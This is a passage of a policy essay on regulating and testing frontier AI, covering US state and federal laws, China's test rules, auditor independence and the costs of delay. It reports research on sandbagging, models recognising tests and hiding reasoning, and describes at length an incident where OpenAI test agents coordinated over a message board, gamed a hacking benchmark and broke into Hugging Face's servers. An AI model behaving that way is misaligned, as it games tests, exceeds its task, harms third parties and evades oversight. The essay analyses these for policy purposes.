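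The state fines look less inadequate given what the state laws require. Publishing a framework or reporting an incident costs little, so a company has little to gain by refusing, and a lawsuit from the attorney general would also bring bad publicity. A $1 million fine may be enough to make a company publish its safety policy, but it is unlikely to make the company keep an expensive promise in that policy if breaking it would let the company beat its competitors.

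### What SB 53 has changed

Before 2026, a company in the United States that broke its own safety framework mainly risked embarrassment. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and the attorney general can sue those that do not. A developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change with a justification. Such a law could permit OpenAI's clause about adjusting its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model.

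In an early dispute over SB 53, in February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, but it admitted that the wording was ambiguous. A regulator would have to decide what the framework required before deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

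The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, published in November 2026, calls SB 53 a critical first step and credits it with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws. It says California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models, make sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also treats some basic choices as unsettled, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be.

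Incident reporting may fall short because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. According to Latham & Watkins, the Illinois definition covers theft of model weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Regulators would surely want to know if an AI agent broke into another company's servers, but if nobody is hurt and the damage is modest, the developer may have to report it only if the agent also deceived the developer.

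John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, is more favourable to rules that rely on disclosure. Bailey considers required transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow, and because transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, concludes from the same rapid change that agencies should have the power to set and update minimum standards. SB 53 instead provides for an annual report to help keep the law current.

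Bailey's argument is strong against a law that fixes particular tests in its text, but weaker against one that lets an agency update them.

### The federal government

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety, but the executive branch has set up voluntary testing. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers submit models for a 30-day review before release. A body within NIST checks for national security risks such as cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. According to Mills, the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval.

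The order also called for a framework for testing whether models can be used to hack. The White House completed the framework by early August, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026) stresses in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the government invites companies to take part and cannot compel them.

Some companies might decline the government review, since a developer loses much more by waiting alone than by waiting with its rivals, as Gan's model showed. The losses from a 30-day review are limited, because the developer can train its next model while the government tests the current one. But a company about to launch a product could still lose customers to a rival that skipped the review.

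Some people also doubt that the testers are independent. In November, the Associated Press reported that staff at the federal testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre, formerly CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Officials with political reasons to favour or punish a company could influence either a voluntary or a mandatory review, though a developer can withdraw from a voluntary one.

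The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July, and it went to two committees. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a bill structured much like the state laws. The bill uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and would make large developers publish and follow safety frameworks and report incidents. The largest of them would also have to hire outside verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. Licensing would give the government some control over who checks the companies, a choice the Illinois law mostly leaves to the developer.

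Obernolte and Trahan have also released a wider discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which nobody had formally introduced by early December. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligent AI, but it has not become law.

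Some of the pressure for a mandatory rule now comes from industry. On 8 December, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked Congress to require safety testing for the most advanced models and to let an agency impose safety standards, much as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. AsiaOne's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Smith considers voluntary disclosure insufficient, even after the White House accord in September.

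### Should federal law displace state law?

In the United States, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all (preemption). The president cannot repeal a state law by order, but can direct federal agencies to oppose it. Trump did so on 11 December 2025, in an order against state AI laws that hindered a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports.

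Six months after the order, Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that Congress and the president should pass something similar but had been unwilling because many of them were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that states have a moral duty to protect their residents unless Congress acts.

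The case for a single federal law is mostly about cost and confusion. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute about a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law would help consumers and companies only if it replaced state rules. Citing experience with other digital technologies, Londono calls a patchwork of state laws "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Another argument is that a federal law would improve safety by binding developers in all 50 states, including developers that try to avoid doing business in the strictest ones.

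So far, however, the state laws differ little. Davis Wright Tremaine describe the three frontier laws as a de facto national standard, because a developer of advanced models is likely to operate in all three states. Latham & Watkins expect companies that already comply in California and New York to need only modest changes for Illinois until its audits begin. The dispute is therefore more about what states might require next, and whether Congress would replace their laws with something weaker, than about the present cost of complying.

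The states have prepared for a federal law. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) says that a state agency can recognise a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent to its own. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard, and breaking it would also break state law. In California and New York, this applies only to incident reports. Illinois also allows it for frameworks and audits, but only if the federal standard requires audits at least as rigorous as its own. These clauses would reduce duplication without forcing the states to accept a weak federal law, unless Congress expressly overrode them.

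For three years after passage, the draft Great American AI Act would displace state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that many members of the new Congress want strict rules, while the administration prefers light ones and can veto a bill. Londono hopes this disagreement will lead to a light federal law, but it could also lead to no law, which would leave regulation to the states.

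### California's next bills

On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers introduced two bills that would go well beyond disclosure. Both are at the start of the legislative process.

AB 1 would make developers assess and address severe risks before using a model internally as well as before releasing it. Evaluators assigned by the state would work inside large developers, so companies could not pick lenient ones. California's Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Developers would not need the state's permission for every model. The bill would also lower the threshold to 10²⁵ calculations, which would bring Heron within the law.

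SB 27 would regulate the pace of AI development. Developers would publish monthly reports, checked by outsiders, on how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. The Office of Emergency Services could cap the share that goes to frontier research, set a minimum for reducing risks, and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research. These powers resemble the AI Futures Project's proposals and would let one state set a common limit on how fast the leading US companies move.

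Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses both bills but would not have supported one like SB 27 a year earlier, fearing officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. Mowshowitz now thinks that self-improving AI could be less than a year away and that the risk is therefore worth taking. Some OpenAI employees also support the bills, although one who likes AB 1 worries about SB 27's caps on shares of computing power. More ambitious state bills strengthen the argument for a national rule, because one state's decision would affect the whole country. Newsweek notes that the Great American AI Act draft, if adopted as written, could conflict with some of the bills' requirements.

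### Britain, Australia and China

Britain has no equivalent law. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, and in December 2026 the government was still resisting calls to make testing mandatory. The institute can report a serious fault, but the developer decides what to do about it.

Australia has proposed a law that would require frontier AI companies operating there to allow independent evaluation of their models and to notify the government quickly of incidents. Parliament has not passed it. Mills reports that an OpenAI agent accessed government files linked to an old Medicare data portal, and that officials have cited this incident as evidence that voluntary arrangements are not enough.

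China has the clearest requirement to pass a test before release. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Guidance from 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, sets numerical pass marks. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of 1,000 questions. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5% of those it should answer.

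The first group of risks covered by China's pre-launch test is content that violates "core socialist values", and others include discrimination and infringement of people's rights. A model could pass by avoiding forbidden political topics and still be able to hack into a company. The rules also exempt models that developers use only for research or internally and don't offer to the public in mainland China. The rules show that a government can make a fast-moving AI industry pass a test before launching its products, but this test was not designed to detect the dangers that worry people most about frontier models.

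## How far can tests before release be trusted?

A developer could run every test that a law requires, report the results honestly and still release a dangerous model. A pass means only that the testers, with the methods and time they had, found no serious problem.

### How a dangerous model can pass

Testers may fail to draw out an ability that a model has, often because they gave it too little time or the wrong tools. A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit FAR.AI, one team trained five models, some of which did worse than they could on certain tasks. Another team tried to identify those models and could not do so reliably, partly because they convincingly imitated weaker ones. Further training worked better, and a single correct example was enough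 to bring back the hidden ability. This training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. But regulators mostly want to know what a model can do, whatever the reason it first did badly, which is a good reason to let testers retrain models as well as question them.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

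A model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly. Covert actions fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. However, the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the model thought it was being tested.

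The researchers noticed this because o3 writes out its reasoning before it acts, but written reasoning can leave things out. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers added hints about the answer to questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows. The institute thinks no other method can yet fully replace reading models' reasoning.

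Even an accurate test result applies only to the version tested. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, after its tests and a trial with some users had gone well. The new version flattered people and encouraged bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases had measured flattery.

A model's behavior also depends on the software and instructions it runs with. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task with the software and instructions of its commercial products than with the sparser ones it uses in research. A customer who connects the same model to different tools and gives it different instructions may lose some of that protection.

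OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update, but a developer cannot recall published weights. Before an open-weight model is published, testers therefore need to retrain it as a malicious user might. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological threats from the training data of small models. The models then withstood retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could. But they could still use dangerous information if someone included it in the prompt.

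### Why release may be the wrong moment

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model might already have set up unauthorised copies of itself or corrupted the training of its successor during internal use. Testing a finished model also reveals little about whether the company monitors all its agents or how it responds when one misbehaves.

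Competition makes the problems of late testing worse. By the time a model is finished, its developer has paid for the training and may have promised customers a launch date, so a bad result is more damaging to the developer than it would have been months earlier. A fault that began early in training may also be hard to remove without repeating much of the work.

### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

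In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a collection of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an AI agent had to attack a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret code, or flag, as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes that should have isolated them from one another and from the internet. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

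Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company also offers to the public.

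Many of the tasks appear to have been impossible. OpenAI reports in its technical account that no model has ever solved 198 of them, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another were among those 198. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent. Agents that could not succeed as intended looked for ways to cheat, and while doing so found they could leave messages for one another on a shared software server. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

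Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, and they could have submitted these for full marks. But after reading the paper on ExploitGym, they wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, and they set out to deceive it. To do better in the test, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and colleagues think the main motive was to find out how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for the answers.

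The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the 17,600 actions Hugging Face traced had failed, and that the agents had run potentially destructive cloud commands only as simulations. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company replaced the affected credentials and informed law enforcement. The agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems, although OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

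Agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried to. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents sooner:

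| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders of incident response still did not grasp the significance in early July |
| 27 June | A security tool detected suspicious activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded the software server, and staff found that they had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
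| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity on OpenAI's systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked its agents to Hugging Face the next day |

The behaviour behind the incident had been developing for months. OpenAI's review of one training run behind the research model found that serious unauthorised communication rose sharply as training went on. Agents had also received rewards after completing tasks by tampering with systems they were not supposed to touch, so OpenAI had in effect been training the model to do some of what it later did to Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, which may explain why it happened when it did.

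A rule that applied only at release would not have covered the research model. More tests of the same kind would not have been enough either, because the attack happened during a test, under conditions chosen to reveal dangerous abilities. Testing the agents one at a time would have missed much of the danger. Of the 533 agents active on the message board around the height of the attack, more than 90% joined in, and together they did things that Wijk and colleagues doubt a single agent could have done.

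### Checks on internal use

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning that they operate without the company's knowledge or control. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), METR concluded that models had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment at all four companies. The evaluator placed inside Anthropic found agents with broad permissions and work that no monitor covered. But the models were so bad at key steps that they could not yet do meaningful damage.

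80,000 Hours recorded its discussion in May, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. They did so to get a better test score, with no evident plan to escape human control. The incident therefore does not directly contradict METR's finding, but it suggests that an assessment of internal risk can be out of date within months.

Companies create many versions of a model during training and could not fully evaluate every one, so a practical rule would base the checks on what a version can access. Before a company connects a model to its code, its network or the training of other models, somebody could examine the model's permissions, confirm that a monitor covers its work, and name a person with the authority to stop it. Naming that person matters because staff noticed the agents on 27 June and let them continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within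 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. It also says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

The researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### When the company pays the tester

Car owners in New York State must have their vehicles' emissions tested, and they can choose which private garage does it. It is illegal for a garage to pass a car that pollutes too much, but doing so pleases the customer. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed, which gave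 them a reason to be lenient.

AI auditors could face stronger pressure to be lenient than garages do. A garage has many customers, but only about five companies develop frontier models, so an auditor that loses one may lose a fifth of its market. To be lenient, a garage also has to falsify a fairly standard measurement, whereas an AI auditor can choose an easier test or soften an uncertain conclusion without lying. However, an AI auditor's report may be public, so experts can criticise it. Training more auditors would ease the shortage, but the emissions study suggests it would also make it easier for a developer to find a lenient one.

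Changing who chooses and pays auditors seems to make their reports more honest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants ordinarily hired their own pollution auditors, but in the experimental group the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Anthropic's suggestion that an agency assign evaluators and an industry fund pay them follows the same approach. However, a second auditor could repeat the pollution measurements in Gujarat, and it is harder to check a judgement about a model's alignment that way.

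A developer can influence an investigation without paying for it. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI set the limits of their investigation and could remove any non-public information from their report. They could not question the research model. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so almost all of the public record of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself. Because there was so much material, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

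METR wants independent investigators to be able to trace the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that this would include searching a model's training data for similar behaviour. In more thorough investigations, they could remove parts of the data and see how the model's behaviour changed.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. The last objection is the most serious because it would apply to any evaluator that works at a company's invitation, however independent it is otherwise.

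### Evidence from more than one moment

Most people who point out these weaknesses want to add other checks, not abandon testing. Evaluators can test a model repeatedly during training, before internal use and after important updates. Repeated tests can catch a change that a single test would miss, although a model may learn to recognise a test it is given often.

Incident reports cover failures that nobody thought to test for, but only those a company has noticed. Hugging Face's public disclosure on 16 July helped OpenAI recognise its own agents' work four days later.

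Outsiders can also review a developer's safety case, which can expose a weak assumption even when every test the developer reports is accurate. METR (2026), for example, reviewed Anthropic's written argument about the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could cause a catastrophe by automating research, then published an updated review in anticipation of changes to Anthropic's report.

Apollo Research is examining four claims about OpenAI's models that could form part of a safety case:

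- Training did not reward attempts to undermine human control.
- Demanding tests do not provoke such attempts.
- Models have not made such attempts during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about doing so, monitors could detect it.

Strong evidence for one claim can partly make up for weak evidence for another. For example, if a model behaves well only because it recognises the tests, records of its internal use may still reveal a problem. But the claims also depend on one another, so finding no suspicious reasoning in training or internal use is much less reassuring if the fourth claim is false.

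### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that embedded evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes owning no shares in the company. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly what its own risk assessors have. It compared them to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks, though those examiners represent a government that can punish the bank.

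OpenAI followed in November with more limited agreements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside the company for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's alignment tests capture deception and similar faults. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training.

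| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Agreed separately for each assessment |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| What the company can remove | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model designs | Confidential information, which may include evidence for a conclusion |
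| Right to discuss removals | METR can say whether it considers them justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

OpenAI cannot remove a finding from Apollo's reports merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This restriction is significant because an employee may know about a skipped test or an ignored warning that left no written record. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

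In September, OpenAI asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible for a security flaw, since early publication could help attackers. But if assessors find evidence that a model is deceptive, a delay could let the company release the model before the public hears about the evidence.

On 12 September, Altman promised evaluators the same access as employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several AI safety researchers say that OpenAI's new safety programme falls far short of that promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

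An embedded evaluator might have understood the message board in May or objected when the ExploitGym run continued in June. But under the current agreements, the evaluator could not have ordered OpenAI to stop.

### What a test can still show

A test that finds a dangerous ability is much more informative than one that finds nothing. If a model breaks into a well-defended practice system without cheating, it has that ability. The same test can show whether a repair worked or a new version is worse than the last. Testers can also check a filter or monitor directly, without knowing what the model would do if it thought nobody was watching.

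A pass is useful evidence too. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80 of them without failing any safe ones. The other 20 pass along with the 900 safe models, so the chance that a model is dangerous falls from 10% to about 2% after a pass. If half of the 80 instead recognise the test and behave well during it, 60 dangerous models pass, and the chance after a pass is about 6%.

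A second check would lower the chance to about 3% if it caught half of those 60 models. It might catch none of them if both checks relied on reading the models' written reasoning. A regulator may therefore gain more from a different kind of evidence, such as training records, than from another test like the first.

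## Could mandatory testing do more harm than good?

A required test costs money and takes time. Some kinds of release may be unable to pass it, and a pass may reassure people who ought to stay worried. Some of the critics who make these points invest in start-ups and want few rules, while others distrust the large AI companies and want stricter rules than those companies propose.

### Who pays and who profits

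Regulatory capture is when companies shape the rules that bind them to protect themselves instead of the public. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* offers a comparison from medicine, in which drug inventors design an approval process so expensive that no generic ever reaches the market. AI companies could similarly use safety concerns to keep out competitors.

The technology writer Cory Doctorow argues in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (September 2026) that the US giants fear competition more than their own models, and would love to stop fighting each other and gain protection from China. *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, which he published the same month, argues that a moratorium would also rescue the companies financially, because they lose money on every new customer and lose more on each new generation of models. That motive does not fit every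 developer equally, since Karpf, another critic, credits Anthropic with two consecutive profitable quarters. A moratorium would also freeze the current ranking, whereas a test lets any challenger that passes overtake the leader.

Investors in start-ups worry about the cost of the rules. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, called bad government policy the biggest threat to small technology companies. Their firm, a16z, invests in such companies.

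Fixed costs weigh more on small firms, and Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, shows how this can help large ones. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors in the week after enforcement began in 2018. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the effect had faded by the end of that year, but it lasted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

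For AI, a 2021 study for the European Commission by Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a quality management system, which the AI Act requires for high-risk uses such as hiring, would cost between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. Frontier testing should cost much more, because it needs weapons experts, skilled hackers and a lot of computing power. Suppose it costs $20 million a year, whatever the developer's size.

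| Developer's annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Main duties under the three US state laws |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% | Exempt |
| $600 million | 3.3% | Covered, if it trains a large enough model |
| $20 billion | 0.1% | Covered, if it trains a large enough model |

The revenue threshold exempts start-ups that the cost of testing would cripple. The threshold for computing power excludes most other small firms. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ calculations costs about $140 million. A company that can pay for such a run can probably afford the tests too.

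Thresholds answer only part of the objection. Relative to its revenue, the $600 million company still bears about 33 times the burden of the $20 billion one. The EU has no revenue threshold, and a training run that reaches its limit of 10²⁵ calculations costs only about $14 million, a cost that will fall as chips improve. Exempt start-ups also build their products on other companies' models, so they have to wait whenever a test delays one of those models.

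A rule's actual costs are stronger evidence against it than the companies' motives for supporting it, because its opponents have motives too. Johnston (2026) reports in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* that the firm is spending tens of millions of dollars to influence AI policy and helped launch a $100 million political fund.

Several critics of the companies also favour regulation. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, but proposes a structure for safety talks. *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) calls for rules not designed by Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf calls an unrestrained race "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes", and believes Amodei's fears are sincere but come second to commercial ambition.

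Developers' objections are mainly about who writes the test. Altman told reporters that OpenAI was open to mandatory testing but that the "right version matters a lot", according to notes relayed in Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. Every developer will lobby for its own version, which is a good reason to have a public agency with its own experts draft the test.

### What a month's delay costs

Supporters of pacing often expect the most from AI. In *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, Byrne (2026) quotes Amodei's belief that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Byrne, a lawyer, objects that there is no evidence that AI will destroy humanity or that state control is the right response. In the November essay, Amodei also counts AI among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If Amodei's hopes are right, delaying AI could lead to preventable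 deaths.

A month's delay is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than the benefit it postpones. Gan's model can provide an estimate of the harm prevented. In its 75% case, the cumulative hazard at full speed is 1.39. One more month gives developers extra safety knowledge, which lowers the hazard by 0.108, but also exposes the world to dangerous systems for longer, which raises it by 0.026, for a net reduction of about 0.08. For a change this small, multiplying by the chance that no catastrophe happens, here 25%, gives the change in probability. A month's shared delay therefore lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 2 percentage points. In the 25% case, the same method gives 1.3 points.

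Delay would also postpone the benefits of AI. If mature AI would prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, a month's delay would mean 2.5 million more deaths. The table shows how much that delay must lower the probability of catastrophe to save more lives than it loses, under both this assumption and a more modest estimate of the benefits.

| Deaths in a catastrophe | If delay costs 2.5 million lives | If delay costs 100,000 lives |
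|---|---|---|
| 80 million | 3.1 points | 0.13 points |
| 800 million | 0.31 points | 0.013 points |
| 8.2 billion (everyone) | 0.03 points | 0.0012 points |

The risk reductions in Gan's model are large enough to justify a month's delay in every case except the one that combines the smallest catastrophe with the largest medical benefit. But the model starts from a 25% or 75% risk, and many people reject both figures. At either level, a month's delay removes about 6% of the total hazard. If the same proportion held at lower levels of risk, a delay that leads to 2.5 million deaths would be justified to prevent extinction only if the total risk were above about 0.5%. Someone who shares Byrne's doubts could consistently refuse to wait. This comparison counts only deaths among people alive now. Including future generations would strengthen the case for delay, while including the economic benefits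 of AI would weaken it.

A 30-day test before release also does less harm than a month's delay to the whole industry, because people keep using the previous model while they wait. But it may achieve less, since the developer can continue its research during the test, and the month reduces the danger only if somebody finds a fault and fixes it.

Delay is most problematic in cyber defence, because attackers may get an equally capable model elsewhere while defenders wait for the approved one. A rule can reduce this problem by letting vetted security teams use a model before its general release, as with the restricted access considered for Heron.

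### Tests that open models cannot pass

Testing rules may be hardest on developers that publish their models' weights. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* reports that on 24 July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared a letter in which 35 companies, including Microsoft, Palantir and a16z, defended open models. Anthropic did not sign. It said it did not want open weights banned, but it asked for mandatory safety tests before the release of every sufficiently capable model. Foundation Capital, an investment firm, argues in *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* that Anthropic's requests, which also included export controls on chips and action against distillation, amount to something close to a ban. The article also says that everyone in this fight is self-interested.

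The argument has some force. If a closed model can help somebody make a weapon, its developer may still pass the test by adding filters. Anyone who downloads open weights can run them without the filters, so an equally capable open model would fail the same test, and the rule would stop only its developer.

Stopping open models would have drawbacks. a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* points out that open tools are cheap and easy to modify, which suits start-ups and researchers. *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) discusses Horowitz's belief that open-source AI is critical for security as well as for innovation and competition.

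Gan's model also provides an argument for openness. If the three developers publish every capability finding immediately, they slow down to the pace they would keep under a common rule. They then all work from one shared frontier, which advances with their average research effort. A developer that does more research brings the final breakthrough forward for everyone but gains no advantage over its rivals, so its chance of winning the prize stays at one in three.

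A shared frontier also removes the hazard externality. A developer's extra research then has a third of the effect on everybody's arrival and a third of the effect on everybody's hazard. Because both effects shrink by the same factor, the developer weighs the full danger against the full benefit, as a common rule would. Average research falls from 50% of computing power to 0.06%, compared with 0.33% if only the contest were removed.

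The result holds only if publication is complete and immediate and foreign rivals cannot exploit it. Real releases meet none of these conditions. In Gan's baseline, even a six-month head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.6. Something must also make developers publish, since the model includes no reason for a company to give away a valuable secret.

Gan also interprets the danger as misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The calculation therefore leaves out the main worry about open weights, which is that a stranger could download a model and use it to attack people. Nobody can recall published weights, so the effects of a mistake in testing them may last for years.

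A company can describe its training methods without releasing its model's weights. It can also release the weights and keep its methods secret, but that does little to end the race. Developers could also let rivals see how capable their unreleased models are without sharing weights or methods. This makes pacing easier to sustain in the game that Fudenberg and Koh studied, and they suggest that embedded evaluators could provide the information.

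A reasonable testing rule would exempt most open models and require the dangerous ones to be tested without filters. Regulators would consider what is already free to download before blocking a release.

### When a pass does damage

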